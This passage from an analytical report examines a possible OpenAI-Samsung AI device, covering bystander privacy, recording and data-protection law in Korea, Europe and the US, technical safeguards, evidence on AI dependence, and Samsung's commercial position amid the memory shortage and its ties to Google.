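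Price and familiarity help to explain the difference from Humane. Meta and EssilorLuxottica launched a $299 range in June, as PYMNTS's *Meta and Essilorluxottica Bet on $299 Smart Glasses* (2026) reported. Smart glasses also work as ordinary glasses or sunglasses when the AI isn't useful, and they rely on the owner's phone rather than trying to replace it. Their sales show that people will wear a camera and microphones on their faces. But today's buyers mostly use the glasses to take pictures, listen to music and ask questions, so the sales aren't evidence that people want the glasses to speak first.

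### Is Altman right about glasses?

Altman complained to Samsung's executives about people who look elsewhere during a conversation. His complaint applies mainly to smart glasses with a display, which made up only 4% of smart glasses shipped in the first half of 2026.

A device without a display can still disrupt a conversation. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people who heard whispered help took 1.6 seconds longer to answer than people without it, and the other person had to wait. The wearers rated the disruption, so nobody recorded how it felt to the other person. Altman's complaint may therefore also apply to earbuds and to any companion that speaks while its owner is talking to someone.

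For tasks people do alone, the evidence supports his other remark to the executives, that glasses would be good for personal productivity. *Pro²Assist* (2026) tested AR glasses that guide people through a task step by step, and 60% of its 20 participants preferred text on the display to other forms of help.

In 2025 Altman said, "I don't like smart glasses," according to Pero (2026), in *Looks Like Smart Glasses Are a 'No' for OpenAI*. He later complained publicly about facing a camera and a light. That complaint applies to the popular models, and strong sales don't resolve it, because the buyer isn't the one facing the camera. Schoon (2026), in *As Android XR nears, smart glasses are only getting more popular*, describes a near-constant backlash against Meta's glasses while their sales were rising.

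Meta has since added an audio-only model. Omitting the camera would remove this objection, but the assistant could no longer see its surroundings. OpenAI would face the same choice with a pendant or a pin. The camera on its reported speaker would at least not be on anyone's face, but a guest across the room might object to it much as Altman objects to glasses.

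## What would such a device collect, and who would answer for it?

Altman told Samsung's executives that society must manage privacy and over-reliance. The best argument for his view is that bystanders, the people whom someone else's device records or analyses without their agreement, can't choose another product as buyers can. A guest who dislikes the camera on a friend's speaker, for example, has no contract with the maker and no access to the settings. A company that collects less may also make a less useful assistant and lose sales to a rival, unless the same rules bind both. Nor can a company decide for everyone where it is acceptable to wear a microphone, such as at a funeral.

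But the maker decides most of the practical questions, including whether the microphone is on by default, what the device sends to a server, how long the server keeps it and whether developers train the next model on it. Regulators usually learn about these choices after the product has gone on sale. South Korea's privacy regulator conceded in August that smart glasses and similar devices raise problems that existing law can't deal with (PIPC, 2026). It promised only a reform plan by the end of 2026, and OpenAI is aiming to release its device in 2027, according to 임 and 박, so OpenAI will probably have made its first set of choices before Korea has new rules. Altman's position is reasonable as a call for regulation, but it doesn't relieve his company of responsibility in the meantime.

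### What the device would learn, and about whom

The owner's data would include speech, location, movement and pictures, along with the messages, calendar and accounts the assistant needs to act. The owner agrees to this collection, at least formally. The G7 data protection authorities' *Smart glasses* (2026), a survey of regulators' positions, questions how meaningful such consent is when a company bundles it with general terms or makes it a condition of using the device. Owners also rarely have access to the raw sensor data, so they have difficulty checking its accuracy or taking it to a competitor.

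The device would collect bystanders' voices and faces, what they say and what is on their screens. Many countries' laws let people ask a company for a copy of their data or ask it to erase the data, but people who don't know they were recorded won't ask.

The device would also infer things that nobody told it. The G7 authorities warn that motion sensors alone can reveal a person's mood, physical health or driving habits. Combined with other data, they could reveal much more. Weekly visits to a clinic and a slower walk suggest an illness, and a sudden end to evening calls with one person suggests a break-up. Such a guess can be more sensitive than any single recording, and the company could still hold it after deleting the recording. Japan's regulator has already addressed a similar case. If an advertising screen uses a camera to work out people's age or sex from their faces, the operator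 has to state that purpose even if it deletes the pictures at once.

### One conversation in a café

Suppose Mina wears a pendant with a microphone and meets her friend Joon, who tells her that he has diabetes and that his marriage is in trouble. Two strangers at the next table are complaining about a colleague. The conversation could pass through seven stages, and the device's design determines who can access it at each one.

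1. The microphone picks up all four people. A device that waits for a spoken trigger can hold a few seconds of sound and keep overwriting them, so there is nothing to obtain later. A proactive assistant has to process everything. Triggers can also fail: Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* describes an owner's allegation that his glasses recorded several conversations when he hadn't said the trigger words.
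2. Software separates the voices. It could discard the strangers here, or keep them in case they turn out to matter.
3. The pendant or Mina's phone turns the speech into text, or sends the sound to a server to do it. If the sound leaves, the server's operator receives Joon's voice and could potentially recognise him elsewhere. If only text leaves, the operator still learns about his diabetes.
4. A model reads the text to decide whether Mina needs help. If it runs on her phone, nobody else sees the text. On an ordinary server, encryption protects the text on the way, but the server has to decrypt it to run the model, so employees with the right access could read it.
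5. The assistant saves a note, perhaps that Joon has diabetes and wouldn't enjoy the bakery. If only Mina's devices hold the key to the note, the company can't read it or give it to anyone. If the company holds the key, then its staff, a hacker or a court might obtain it.
6. The company selects some conversations for checking or training. Contractors may then read or listen to them.
7. Mina deletes the conversation. It disappears from her account, and the company erases its own copies later, unless it has a reason to keep them.

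Mina can probably influence some of these stages through her settings. Joon and the strangers can't influence any.

Stage six has already caused trouble for the best-selling smart glasses. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers reported that workers at Sama, a contractor in Kenya, had reviewed footage from Ray-Ban Meta glasses of people changing clothes and using bathrooms (Hong, 2026, *‘Feeding the beast’*). Meta says it may review what people share with its AI to improve its products, and that it filters the data to help remove identifying information. A lawsuit alleges that some workers could still see recognisable faces.

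Deleting the original data after a model has been trained on it doesn't undo the training. The American law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that Granola, which makes an app that takes notes in meetings, acknowledges in its privacy policy that nobody can extract data from a model once training is complete.

### How a court overrode ChatGPT's delete button

Stage seven, deletion, failed for OpenAI in 2025. News publishers suing the company for copyright infringement wanted it to keep ChatGPT's records as evidence. In January the judge refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI resisted, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

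In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang, having received no commitment from OpenAI, ordered the company on May 13, 2025, to preserve and separate all output records it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI asked her to reconsider or narrow the order, but she refused within days, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

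OpenAI's duty to keep new records ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the records it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to go on preserving records from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

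On January 5, 2026, the court upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give the publishers ordinary chats too, Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) reported. The orders covered 20 million ChatGPT records with identifying details removed, a tiny sample of the tens of billions the company keeps. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* notes that the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that this would invade its users' privacy.

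OpenAI had tried to keep its promise, but the court overrode it. The order affected only data that reached OpenAI, so if Mina's pendant had processed the café conversation itself and sent nothing, OpenAI would have had nothing to preserve. Removing names would protect Joon less than it protects typed questions, because anyone who knew him could recognise him from the story of his marriage.

### South Korea has one rule for cameras and another for conversations

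South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) has had a rule on mobile cameras since September 2023. The rule was written mainly for robots, drones and self-driving cars, but it also covers glasses and watches. Anyone who uses such a camera for work in a public place must signal that they are filming, for instance with a light, a sound or a sign. They may then film people who don't object, within reasonable limits. Prighter's *Restriction on Operation of Mobile Visual Data Processing Devices*, an English text of the rule, includes a separate ban on filming in places such as toilets and changing rooms, except in emergencies.

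The main gap is private use. Shin & Kim's *AI웨어러블 기기의 확산과 법적 쟁점* (2026), a Korean law firm's guide to AI wearables, explains that the duty to signal doesn't apply to someone wearing the device for personal purposes. Criminal law still punishes sexual filming, and people can sue over misuse of their image. If the device identifies people from their faces, PIPA generally requires separate consent from each of them.

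Recording sound carries more legal risk for the owner. The Protection of Communications Secrets Act punishes recording a private conversation between other people with one to ten years in prison. 김, writing for the Korean legal news site 한국법률일보, reported a 2022 Supreme Court case about a man in a church office who used his phone to record others chatting over a game. The trial court acquitted him because he was close enough to hear them without the phone, but the appeal court convicted him and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It said judges should consider what the speakers expected, what they were discussing, how many people were present and what kind of place it was.

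By that test, Mina's pendant could break the law by recording the strangers, although a café is more public than an office. A court in Daegu acquitted someone who recorded workplace abuse that everyone in the room could hear, according to Daum's *Court rules recording verbal abuse between third parties in office*.

The law also prohibits listening to such conversations with an electronic device, which could be a serious problem for a proactive assistant. *2023도8603 통신비밀보호법위반* (2024), another judgment of the Supreme Court (대법원), defines listening as eavesdropping on the content in real time. A pendant that analyses the strangers' talk might therefore count as listening even if it saves nothing. No court seems to have decided whether software can "listen" when no person hears the words, so a company selling the device in Korea would be taking a risk.

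Recording her own conversation with Joon is safer for Mina, because the criminal ban covers only conversations between other people. 대법원's *2025다204730 손해배상 청구의 소* (2025) confirms that people have a right to control their own voice, but that secretly recording one's own conversation doesn't by itself violate it. A manager had recorded an employee while explaining that the office would close, and used the recording only in the legal dispute that followed. The judges added that deceiving someone who has explicitly objected, or distributing the recording, could be unlawful. They didn't consider whether sending a recording to an AI company counts as distribution.

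A PIPA amendment due to take effect in September 2026 also raises the penalties for companies. The regulator will be able to fine a company up to 10% of its total turnover for the worst violations, as Shin & Kim explained in June. These include repeating a violation within three years, intentionally or through gross negligence, and harming at least ten million people. Samsung Electronics had sales of about 301 trillion won in 2024, so its maximum fine would be about 30 trillion won. A real fine would almost certainly be far smaller, but the risk gives Samsung a reason to care what OpenAI does with the data.

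Another proposal, a bill that a parliamentary committee approved in May, would loosen the rules by letting companies use personal data to develop AI under certain conditions. The bill responds to the industry's argument, described by Shin & Kim, that anonymised sound and pictures often make poor training material. If it became law, Korea would combine heavier penalties for careless companies with more freedom for careful ones to train on the data they collect.

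### European law exempts the owner but not the company

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so someone who records another person for her own use is probably exempt. If she posts the recording online, she usually isn't. *Inteligentne okulary* (2026), guidance from Poland's data protection authority, UODO, warns wearers of smart glasses that they are then responsible for what they collect and share.

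Even private recording may not always qualify for the household exemption. In the 2014 case Ryneš, the EU's highest court ruled that a man couldn't rely on the exemption for a security camera on his home, because it also filmed the street. The same reasoning could apply to a pendant worn in public all day, though the court was considering a fixed camera.

The exemption doesn't extend to OpenAI or Samsung, because the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household recording. The company processing the café conversation would need a legal ground for using Joon's data, and the G7 authorities accept that getting consent from people in the background can be impossible in practice. The company could instead argue that it has a legitimate interest that outweighs Joon's. That argument isn't enough for health information, which usually requires explicit consent or one of a few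 narrow exceptions, so Joon's sentence about diabetes may be harder to process lawfully than anything else he says. Training a model on it is a further purpose and would need its own justification.

In 2026, European regulators mostly issued warnings and plans about smart glasses. *Smart glasses* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, reports a survey of 2,128 adults in which 67% thought the glasses put people's privacy at risk. CNIL asked its European counterparts to work together on the legal questions. It also reminded wearers that under French criminal law, filming someone in a private place without consent can lead to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine.

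### American plaintiffs are testing the recording laws

US federal law allows recording a conversation if one participant consents. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent. In California, a victim can claim $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss. If 100,000 people each proved one violation, damages would total $500 million.

California's law is difficult to apply in a café because it protects only confidential conversations, which excludes those that the speakers should expect others to overhear. Joon, speaking quietly in a corner, would have a better claim than the strangers if they were talking loudly.

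Plaintiffs' lawyers have used these laws against AI companies by arguing that a company whose software analyses a call is a third party eavesdropping on it. In August 2025 a federal court allowed such a case to proceed, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider*. Holland & Knight (2026) found that many, but not all, of the early rulings had favoured the plaintiffs by May 2026. These rulings let the cases go ahead but don't establish that the companies broke the law.

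Some judges have asked whether the AI company is able to use the recordings for its own purposes. If it is, it looks more like an eavesdropper than a tape recorder in the customer's hand. A promise never to train on conversations could therefore help OpenAI in court as well as with customers, especially if the system made this impossible.

*The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes two lawsuits from July 2026. In one, a woman says SoundHound's software answered and transcribed her calls to restaurants. In the other, a plaintiff says Granola recorded an online meeting through another participant's app. Like Joon, the second plaintiff never used the product or agreed to its terms. Barnes & Thornburg's lawyers doubt that the federal part of the Granola case will succeed, because the Granola user's consent may be enough.

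The lawyers who sued Meta over its glasses in California in March 2026 expanded the case on August 31 to include bystanders who had never worn the glasses but say the glasses recorded them. The lawyers argue that even someone who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded hasn't agreed to let workers overseas inspect the recording. Meta denies the allegations, and the court hasn't ruled on them. A decision would be the best available guide to how American courts would treat a companion device.

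### If Samsung built it and OpenAI ran the model

Under the GDPR, the company that decides why and how to use personal data is a "controller" and carries most of the responsibility. A company that only follows a controller's instructions is a "processor" and has fewer duties. Companies that make these decisions together are joint controllers. These roles depend on what the companies actually do, so a contract that calls Samsung "the hardware supplier" wouldn't determine its role.

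| Arrangement | Who decides how to use the data | Who would probably answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung supplies memory and a screen for OpenAI's device | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Samsung controls what the sensors send, and OpenAI runs the model and keeps the data | Both | Both for collecting and sending it, OpenAI for later training |
| Samsung sells the device, and OpenAI processes data only on its instructions | Samsung | Mainly Samsung, but OpenAI for its own security failures |

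The middle arrangement comes closest to a "joint device" and is also the riskiest for Samsung. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled on a clothing shop, Fashion ID, whose website had a Facebook "Like" button that sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, even though the shop never saw it, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. Samsung could likewise be responsible for a microphone whose recordings only OpenAI receives.

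Joint controllers have to agree who does what, but Joon could bring his complaint to either of them. If both were responsible for the same harm, he could claim all his compensation from one, which could then try to recover a share from the other. The position is less clear in Korea, where Shin & Kim say it could be disputed whether the manufacturer, the AI provider or the user is liable when an AI wearable harms a third party by misidentifying someone or misreading a situation.

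American plaintiffs are already suing hardware makers alongside AI companies. The *Stearns v Meta Samasource and Luxottica complaint* (2026) names Meta, which runs the AI, its labelling contractor Samasource and the eyewear maker Luxottica. The *Canady v Meta and Luxottica complaint* (2026) brings claims against Meta and Luxottica under federal and Californian recording law. Luxottica may show that it had no part in handling the data, but a hardware partner whose brand is on the product should still expect to pay for lawyers. Samsung would be wise to settle who controls the recordings before it discusses the device's physical design.

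### Which protections work?

Indicator lights are the most common protection and probably the weakest. CNIL says their range is limited and that some uses have no light. The G7 authorities say some regulators doubt that the lights give the public enough notice, because nobody has tested them thoroughly in the field. Asia Business Daily's *AI Technology Raises Privacy Concerns for Smart Glasses* reports that people can also buy a device that hides the light without disabling the camera.

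*Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July Meta introduced a fix to stop people disabling the recording light on its smart glasses, while also testing "super-sensing" glasses that would keep the light off. New York's courts decided not to rely on such lights and, from July 20, banned all recording eyewear, including prescription glasses with a camera, from all 1,240 courts in the state.

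A light is even less useful on a device that never stops sensing, because it would always be on. Joon could see that the pendant was working, but not whether it was saving his words. A physical switch or a cover that slides over the camera is easier to trust, and Canada's privacy regulator recommends both. But they stop the assistant from sensing anything, so owners who want proactive help will leave the switch on and the cover open.

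On-device processing does much more, because it removes the company's servers, contractors and training from the café example. It would also have kept the conversation out of the preservation order. The strangers still have no say, however, and under Korean law the processing may still count as listening. The owner's device also becomes a detailed record that a thief or a jealous partner could open. Some processing would still have to happen on a server.

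Short retention limits the damage from a leak, and from a court order if the company has deleted the data before the order arrives. European regulators say companies should delete raw sensor data once they have extracted what they need. But an assistant becomes useful by remembering its owner's habits, and deleting recordings after an hour would do little if the company kept the note about Joon's diabetes for years. The retention limit would have to cover notes and inferences too.

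In confidential computing, a server's processor runs the AI model in a protected area of encrypted memory, so the server's owner can't normally read the conversation. Before sending anything, the user's device checks cryptographic proof of which software the server is running. Apple has run some of its AI in a similar way since 2024, in a system called Private Cloud Compute, and lets outside researchers inspect the software.

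Confidential computing offers good but not absolute protection. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. An attacker needs physical access to the server, which rules out most hackers but not the data centre's operator. Confidential computing also protects data only while the approved software keeps it inside the protected area, so a transcript that the software writes to an ordinary database loses that protection.

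For the café conversation, the best combination would be for the pendant to discard the strangers' voices and for Mina's phone to transcribe and interpret the rest, using a protected server only when necessary. The company would also give up training on the results, which may be the hardest part for OpenAI to accept. Outsiders can inspect software and test hardware, but they can't easily check whether a company has kept a promise not to train on the results.

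### Does the help make people dependent?

Altman's other concern was excessive dependence on AI. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial on this in March 2025. In it, 981 adults used ChatGPT daily for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

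People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. Voice initially seemed better than text, but its advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, though less dependent on the chatbot.

The trial doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. The researchers controlled the type of conversation but not how long people talked, and lonely people may have talked for longer. There was also no comparison group without a chatbot. Average use was about five minutes a day, far less contact than someone would have with a companion they wore all day.

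Severe attachment seems to be rare but affects many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that came to 1.2 million people.

People can also come to depend on AI for skills. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so other changes during those months may explain the drop.

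A small randomised trial that Anthropic researchers published in January 2026 supports the concern. They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others. People who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. The trial covered a single short task, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last.

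These studies tested AI that people chose to consult. A proactive assistant could make dependence worse, because its owner would no longer practise noticing when they need help. It could also reduce dependence by giving a short reminder and leaving the person to do the task. OpenAI could test this by randomly giving early owners either a version that speaks first or one that waits to be asked, then comparing how well the two groups manage with the device switched off. Outside researchers could design the trial but would need OpenAI's cooperation to run it.

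## Would Samsung gain, and would this be an alliance against Apple?

If Samsung and OpenAI built a device together, they would have to agree on how to divide responsibility for its recordings, who sells it, who writes the software and who keeps the money. Samsung could gain or lose depending on those terms.

### Four forms the cooperation could take

Neither company has published any terms, so the table shows what each kind of deal would normally involve.

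| Arrangement | Who has the customer? | Who has the data? | Who controls the software? | Who gets the profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung supplies parts | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Samsung earns a margin on its parts, OpenAI keeps the rest |
| Samsung assembles OpenAI's design | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Samsung earns a fee per device, OpenAI keeps the rest |
| Both develop a device under a shared brand | Whichever company runs the user's account | Both, on terms they negotiate | OpenAI the assistant, the rest open | They split the hardware profit and argue over subscriptions |
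| Samsung builds a Galaxy product around ChatGPT | Samsung | OpenAI the conversations, Samsung the rest | Google, Samsung and OpenAI each control a layer | Samsung on hardware, OpenAI on subscriptions |

Supplying parts would require the least from Samsung. OpenAI would buy memory, a screen or a battery as other customers do, and Samsung's phone division might not be involved. Most of the companies' existing ties are of this kind. In September, The News International's *OpenAI deepens Samsung partnership to co-develop AI chips* (2026) described a closer relationship, calling OpenAI a "co-designer of the chips running inside its own products". The next day, OpenAI's Korean office played down the remark behind the story.

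Qué! interpreted Altman's wish as contract assembly, the arrangement that would suit Samsung worst. Foxconn, the largest assembler of other companies' electronics, keeps about 3% of its revenue as operating profit, or about $6 on a device that costs $200 to make. Samsung pays Chinese contractors to make some of its own cheaper phones, so taking on the same work for OpenAI would be odd.

A shared brand fits the word "joint" best, and Samsung has tried one before. It built the Nexus S in 2010 and the Galaxy Nexus in 2011 with Google, which controlled the software. Google later made Nexus phones with other manufacturers, and in 2016 introduced its own Pixel phones, which now compete with Samsung's. OpenAI could do the same once it learned to make and sell hardware, so Samsung would want some years of exclusivity, or rights to the technology, before sharing what it knows.

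Samsung would also want part of the subscription income. Someone who paid $20 a month, the launch price of ChatGPT Plus, would spend $720 over three years, more than the $682 that the research firm IDC expects the average smartphone to cost in 2027. Much of the $720 would go on running the models, but if Samsung shared only the hardware profit, it would get none of the income that grows after the sale.

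A Galaxy product built around ChatGPT would be the safest option for Samsung. Samsung would keep its customers, brand and shops, and could later replace OpenAI with another supplier. Those same advantages may make OpenAI reluctant, and its experience with ChatGPT inside Apple's software, described below, gives it reason to be cautious.

### What Samsung could contribute, and what it might fear

OpenAI has designers and models but has never sold a mass-market device. The Samsung group makes memory, storage, screens, batteries and camera modules, and owns Harman, which makes JBL speakers. Samsung Electronics has phone factories in Vietnam, India and South Korea, and it sells and repairs products in most countries. OpenAI can buy parts and assembly elsewhere, and reportedly has done so for its first products, but Samsung's shops and repair centres would be much harder to copy.

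*OpenAI's Smartphone Push: Bold Vision, Brutal Headwinds* (2026), from the research firm TechInsights, questions whether timing, market structure and economics favour OpenAI. A partner with Samsung's reach would help with at least the last two.

Some parts of Samsung could use the business. Rupani (2026), in *Samsung postQ snapshot*, attributed the company's strong first quarter to memory for AI but noted weakness in displays and some consumer products. The display business would gain work from a new device with a screen, but not from a screenless speaker.

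Samsung's larger worry is that an assistant could make its phones interchangeable with other brands. Farooqui (2026) argues in *Galaxy AI redefined mobile AI but OpenAI could make it entirely obsolete* that a phone whose agents handle whole tasks would threaten Samsung's own AI features. If the assistant knew its owner's habits and worked equally well on any phone, the owner would have less reason to buy another Galaxy.

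Apple and Google have more to lose than Samsung if apps decline, because they run the main app stores and take a commission on many sales. Samsung has a small app store but earns most of its phone income from hardware. Losing its distinctiveness would hurt it more than losing app revenue.

Samsung's fear of ending up making hardware for somebody else's assistant is a reason to join only if it gets a lasting share of the software or the customer relationship. As a parts supplier, it would earn money but end up in the position it fears.

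Qualcomm's chief executive has said that several AI firms have started work on phones, according to Shaik (2026) in *AI firms planning to launch phones to rival Apple, Samsung, and others*. Qualcomm sells processors to phone makers, so he is well placed to know, though he also benefits from talk of new customers. If he is right, Samsung will face competition from these phones even if it turns OpenAI down, but it will also have other possible partners.

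### Samsung's commitments to Google

Samsung's Galaxy phones run on Google's Android, and their AI features rely heavily on Google's Gemini models. In January 2026 Roh Tae-moon, the head of Samsung's device business, said the company planned to have Galaxy AI on 800 million mobile devices that year, up from about 400 million. The technology commentator Michael Parekh says this is a bigger boost to Gemini's distribution than people may realise, at a time when AI companies were competing on distribution as well as model ability.

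Google pays Samsung for this position. A Google executive testified in 2023 that the company had agreed to pay Samsung $8 billion over four years to keep Google's search, assistant and app store as defaults on Galaxy phones. In April 2025 another executive testified that Google had started paying Samsung monthly in January to preinstall Gemini, under a contract of at least two years. That minimum term would end around January 2027.

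The timing suggests that Samsung could also use Altman's interest as leverage in its next negotiations with Google, even if it never builds anything with OpenAI. There is no evidence that it has done so.

US court rulings have given Samsung a little more room to offer a rival to Google's Gemini assistant. In September 2025 a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for Gemini, and in December he limited its default agreements to one year. Google appealed. The rulings still let Google pay Samsung to feature Gemini, so Samsung still has a financial incentive to do so.

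A device with a new operating system would strain Samsung's relationship with Google more than adding another assistant would. In 2021 South Korea's competition regulator fined Google about 207 billion won over contracts that stopped manufacturers from using modified versions of Android. It cited Samsung's first smartwatch, from 2013, which Samsung moved from a modified Android to its own Tizen system after Google objected.

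Samsung's attempts to become independent of Google have mostly failed. Farooqui (2026), in *Samsung builds the AI future that Google owns and Apple perfects*, lists Tizen, the Bixby assistant and Samsung's payment, browser and email apps as parts of an independent system that Samsung never completed. Samsung meant Bixby to keep Google's assistant from taking over its phones, but since the Galaxy S25 in January 2025, holding the side button has opened Google's Gemini by default.

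That history could be a reason to work with OpenAI, since Samsung might get a strong assistant that it couldn't build itself. But Samsung would then depend on OpenAI, and it would still depend on Google too unless OpenAI also supplied an operating system and a store.

Samsung and Google's newest joint product makes a sudden break between them even less likely. Samsung began taking US orders for its Gemini glasses the day after Financial News published Altman's remarks. The glasses follow the Galaxy XR headset, which Samsung developed with Google and Qualcomm and released in October 2025. Samsung has just entered this category with Google, so it has little reason to confuse its customers by announcing a competing device with OpenAI.

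### Room for more than one assistant

Samsung has chosen not to commit to a single AI assistant. Android Authority's *Samsung has its eye on Perplexity and OpenAI* reported in July 2025 that Samsung was talking to both companies about the Galaxy S26. Choi Won-joon, president of Samsung's mobile division, said it was "open to any AI agent" that was competitive and gave people the best experience, according to ChannelNews' *Samsung Eyes Broader AI Integration for Galaxy S26 Amid Foldable iPhone Rumours*.

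Samsung chose Perplexity as the additional assistant, announcing in February 2026 that Galaxy S26 owners would be able to call it by voice, alongside Gemini and an updated Bixby. OpenAI had apparently been a candidate before. *Samsung's potential integration of ChatGPT raises questions regarding relationship with Google* (Chiang and Chen) described reports of similar talks in November 2024.

None of this rules out a deal with OpenAI. Samsung carries Gemini, Perplexity and Bixby, so it could add ChatGPT without dropping a partner, and staff in its device division already use ChatGPT alongside Gemini and Claude. But under Choi's policy, assistants are features that Samsung selects for its own phones. Altman described a device in which the AI takes the initiative, and it's hard to see how three or four assistants could all do that at once. They would either compete to interrupt the owner or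 need another program to choose between them, and whoever controlled that program would have the strongest position.

### Would Samsung be helping a competitor?

Shaik describes OpenAI's reported phone as a new rival to Samsung as well as Apple. It would probably compete with the expensive Galaxy models, which matter most to the phone division's profits.

Whether Samsung would gain from supplying such a rival depends on what would happen if it refused. Suppose Samsung earns $40 on the parts in each OpenAI phone and $100 on each Galaxy it sells (both figures are invented). If OpenAI could get the same parts from others, refusing would lose Samsung the $40 without saving any Galaxy sales. But if OpenAI could build an extra phone only with Samsung's help, Samsung would gain from supplying the parts only if the chance of that phone replacing a Galaxy was below 40%.

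OpenAI could normally buy screens and batteries from other suppliers. But memory has few large makers, and if one refused to supply OpenAI, a replacement could be hard to find at the moment. Samsung's shops and brand could also win buyers whom OpenAI wouldn't reach alone, and some of those buyers would otherwise buy a Galaxy.

Under a shared brand, Samsung would also receive part of the hardware profit, which would make up for more lost sales. If its share were $70 a phone, the break-even point in the example would rise to 70%. The phone division could reasonably support a home or wearable device that people bought in addition to a Galaxy, while opposing a phone.

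### How the memory shortage changes the bargaining

AI companies are buying so much memory that phones have become scarcer and more expensive. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the memory that stores files, according to an IDC forecast reported on December 3 in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

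| IDC's forecast, change from the year before | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | −14% | −12.6% |
| Android phones shipped | −21.4% | −15.8% |
| Average smartphone price | +28.7% | +16.5% |

Together, the declines would reduce annual shipments from 1.27 billion phones in 2025 to 953 million in 2027. IDC expects the steepest drop in phones costing less than $200, from 533 million to about 180 million over the same period. Because the remaining phones would cost more, it still expects total revenue to rise by 1.9% in 2027, to $650 billion.

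Phone shipments have already started to decline. In the third quarter of 2026, they were 22% lower than a year earlier, the largest fall on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Nabila Popal, who directs IDC's device research, said memory costs had risen about 350% in a year. Her colleague Francisco Jeronimo expects companies with "scale, secure supply and a premium mix" to gain share. Samsung and Apple both fit that description, and both were gaining share.

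OpenAI has none of these advantages in phones. It would enter a shrinking market and need memory while larger manufacturers were struggling to get enough. If it launched in late 2027, it would do so before the relief IDC expects in the second half of 2028. Gangwar notes that other reports put the end of the shortage in 2029 or 2030. A partner that makes its own memory would be especially valuable during a shortage.

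Samsung has little need for OpenAI's money. S&P Global (2026) reports that Samsung's free cash flow in the second quarter, the money left after investment, was 91 trillion won, about 66% more than analysts expected. Analysts forecast revenue of 742 trillion won for the whole year, almost two and a half times the 2024 figure. Samsung also spent less on new plant and equipment than analysts had expected, so it doesn't seem desperate to end the shortage quickly.

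The shortage affects Samsung's two main divisions differently, however. The chip division profits from high memory prices, while the phone division has to pay them and raise the price of its phones. Even if the phone division gets its memory from within Samsung, each chip that goes into a Galaxy is one the chip division can't sell to an AI company. Jeronimo says many people are keeping their old phones for longer. A new kind of device would give the phone division something to sell them, provided it didn't need much memory.

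IDC's forecast also gives Samsung a reason to settle terms early. Samsung can choose among customers now, but when supply catches up with demand, it will be more interested in buyers who have promised to keep ordering, and OpenAI will be able to ask for more. That change could begin around the likely launch date of a joint phone, 2028 or later.

### Could the device offer be a way to get chips?

Altman may have hoped that an offer to the phone division would make Samsung more willing to supply memory. No source reports that he connected the two, so this is an inference.

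A device would add little to chip orders. Kuo's upper estimate for OpenAI's phone was 30 million units over two years. If each had 12 gigabytes of DRAM, they would need 360 million gigabytes in total, or about 144,000 wafers at a very rough yield of 2,500 gigabytes per modern wafer. At the companies' 2025 production target of 900,000 wafers a month, the factories would make that many in about five days.

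A joint device could matter more as an inducement for Samsung to supply OpenAI with HBM. Samsung has sold its expected HBM output for 2027, and when every buyer is prepared to pay, a supplier can choose among them for other reasons. It may prefer the customer that commits for longest, pays in advance or offers business to another division, as OpenAI would with a joint device.

There are good reasons to doubt the theory. Altman was already talking about a device to replace the smartphone in January 2025, well before the worst of the shortage. He also visited SK Group on the same day as Samsung. SK hynix makes memory but not phones, so he evidently had reasons to discuss supply that were unrelated to a device. And an offer that benefits Samsung's phone division might not sway the managers who allocate chips. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, would have to make that trade for the whole company.

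Both motives could be genuine. OpenAI needs memory for its data centres and would need it for a phone too, so it has reason to stay on good terms with a company that can supply both. The theory would be more convincing if the companies signed a device agreement and a long-term memory contract together.

### The case for an alliance against Apple

임 and 박 interpreted Altman's remark as a wish to challenge Apple's dominance. This makes sense as a description of the market. Apple sold about three-fifths of the phones that cost $600 or more in the first half of 2025, and Samsung about a fifth, according to Counterpoint Research. Any company that wants to replace the smartphone will have to win over many iPhone owners.

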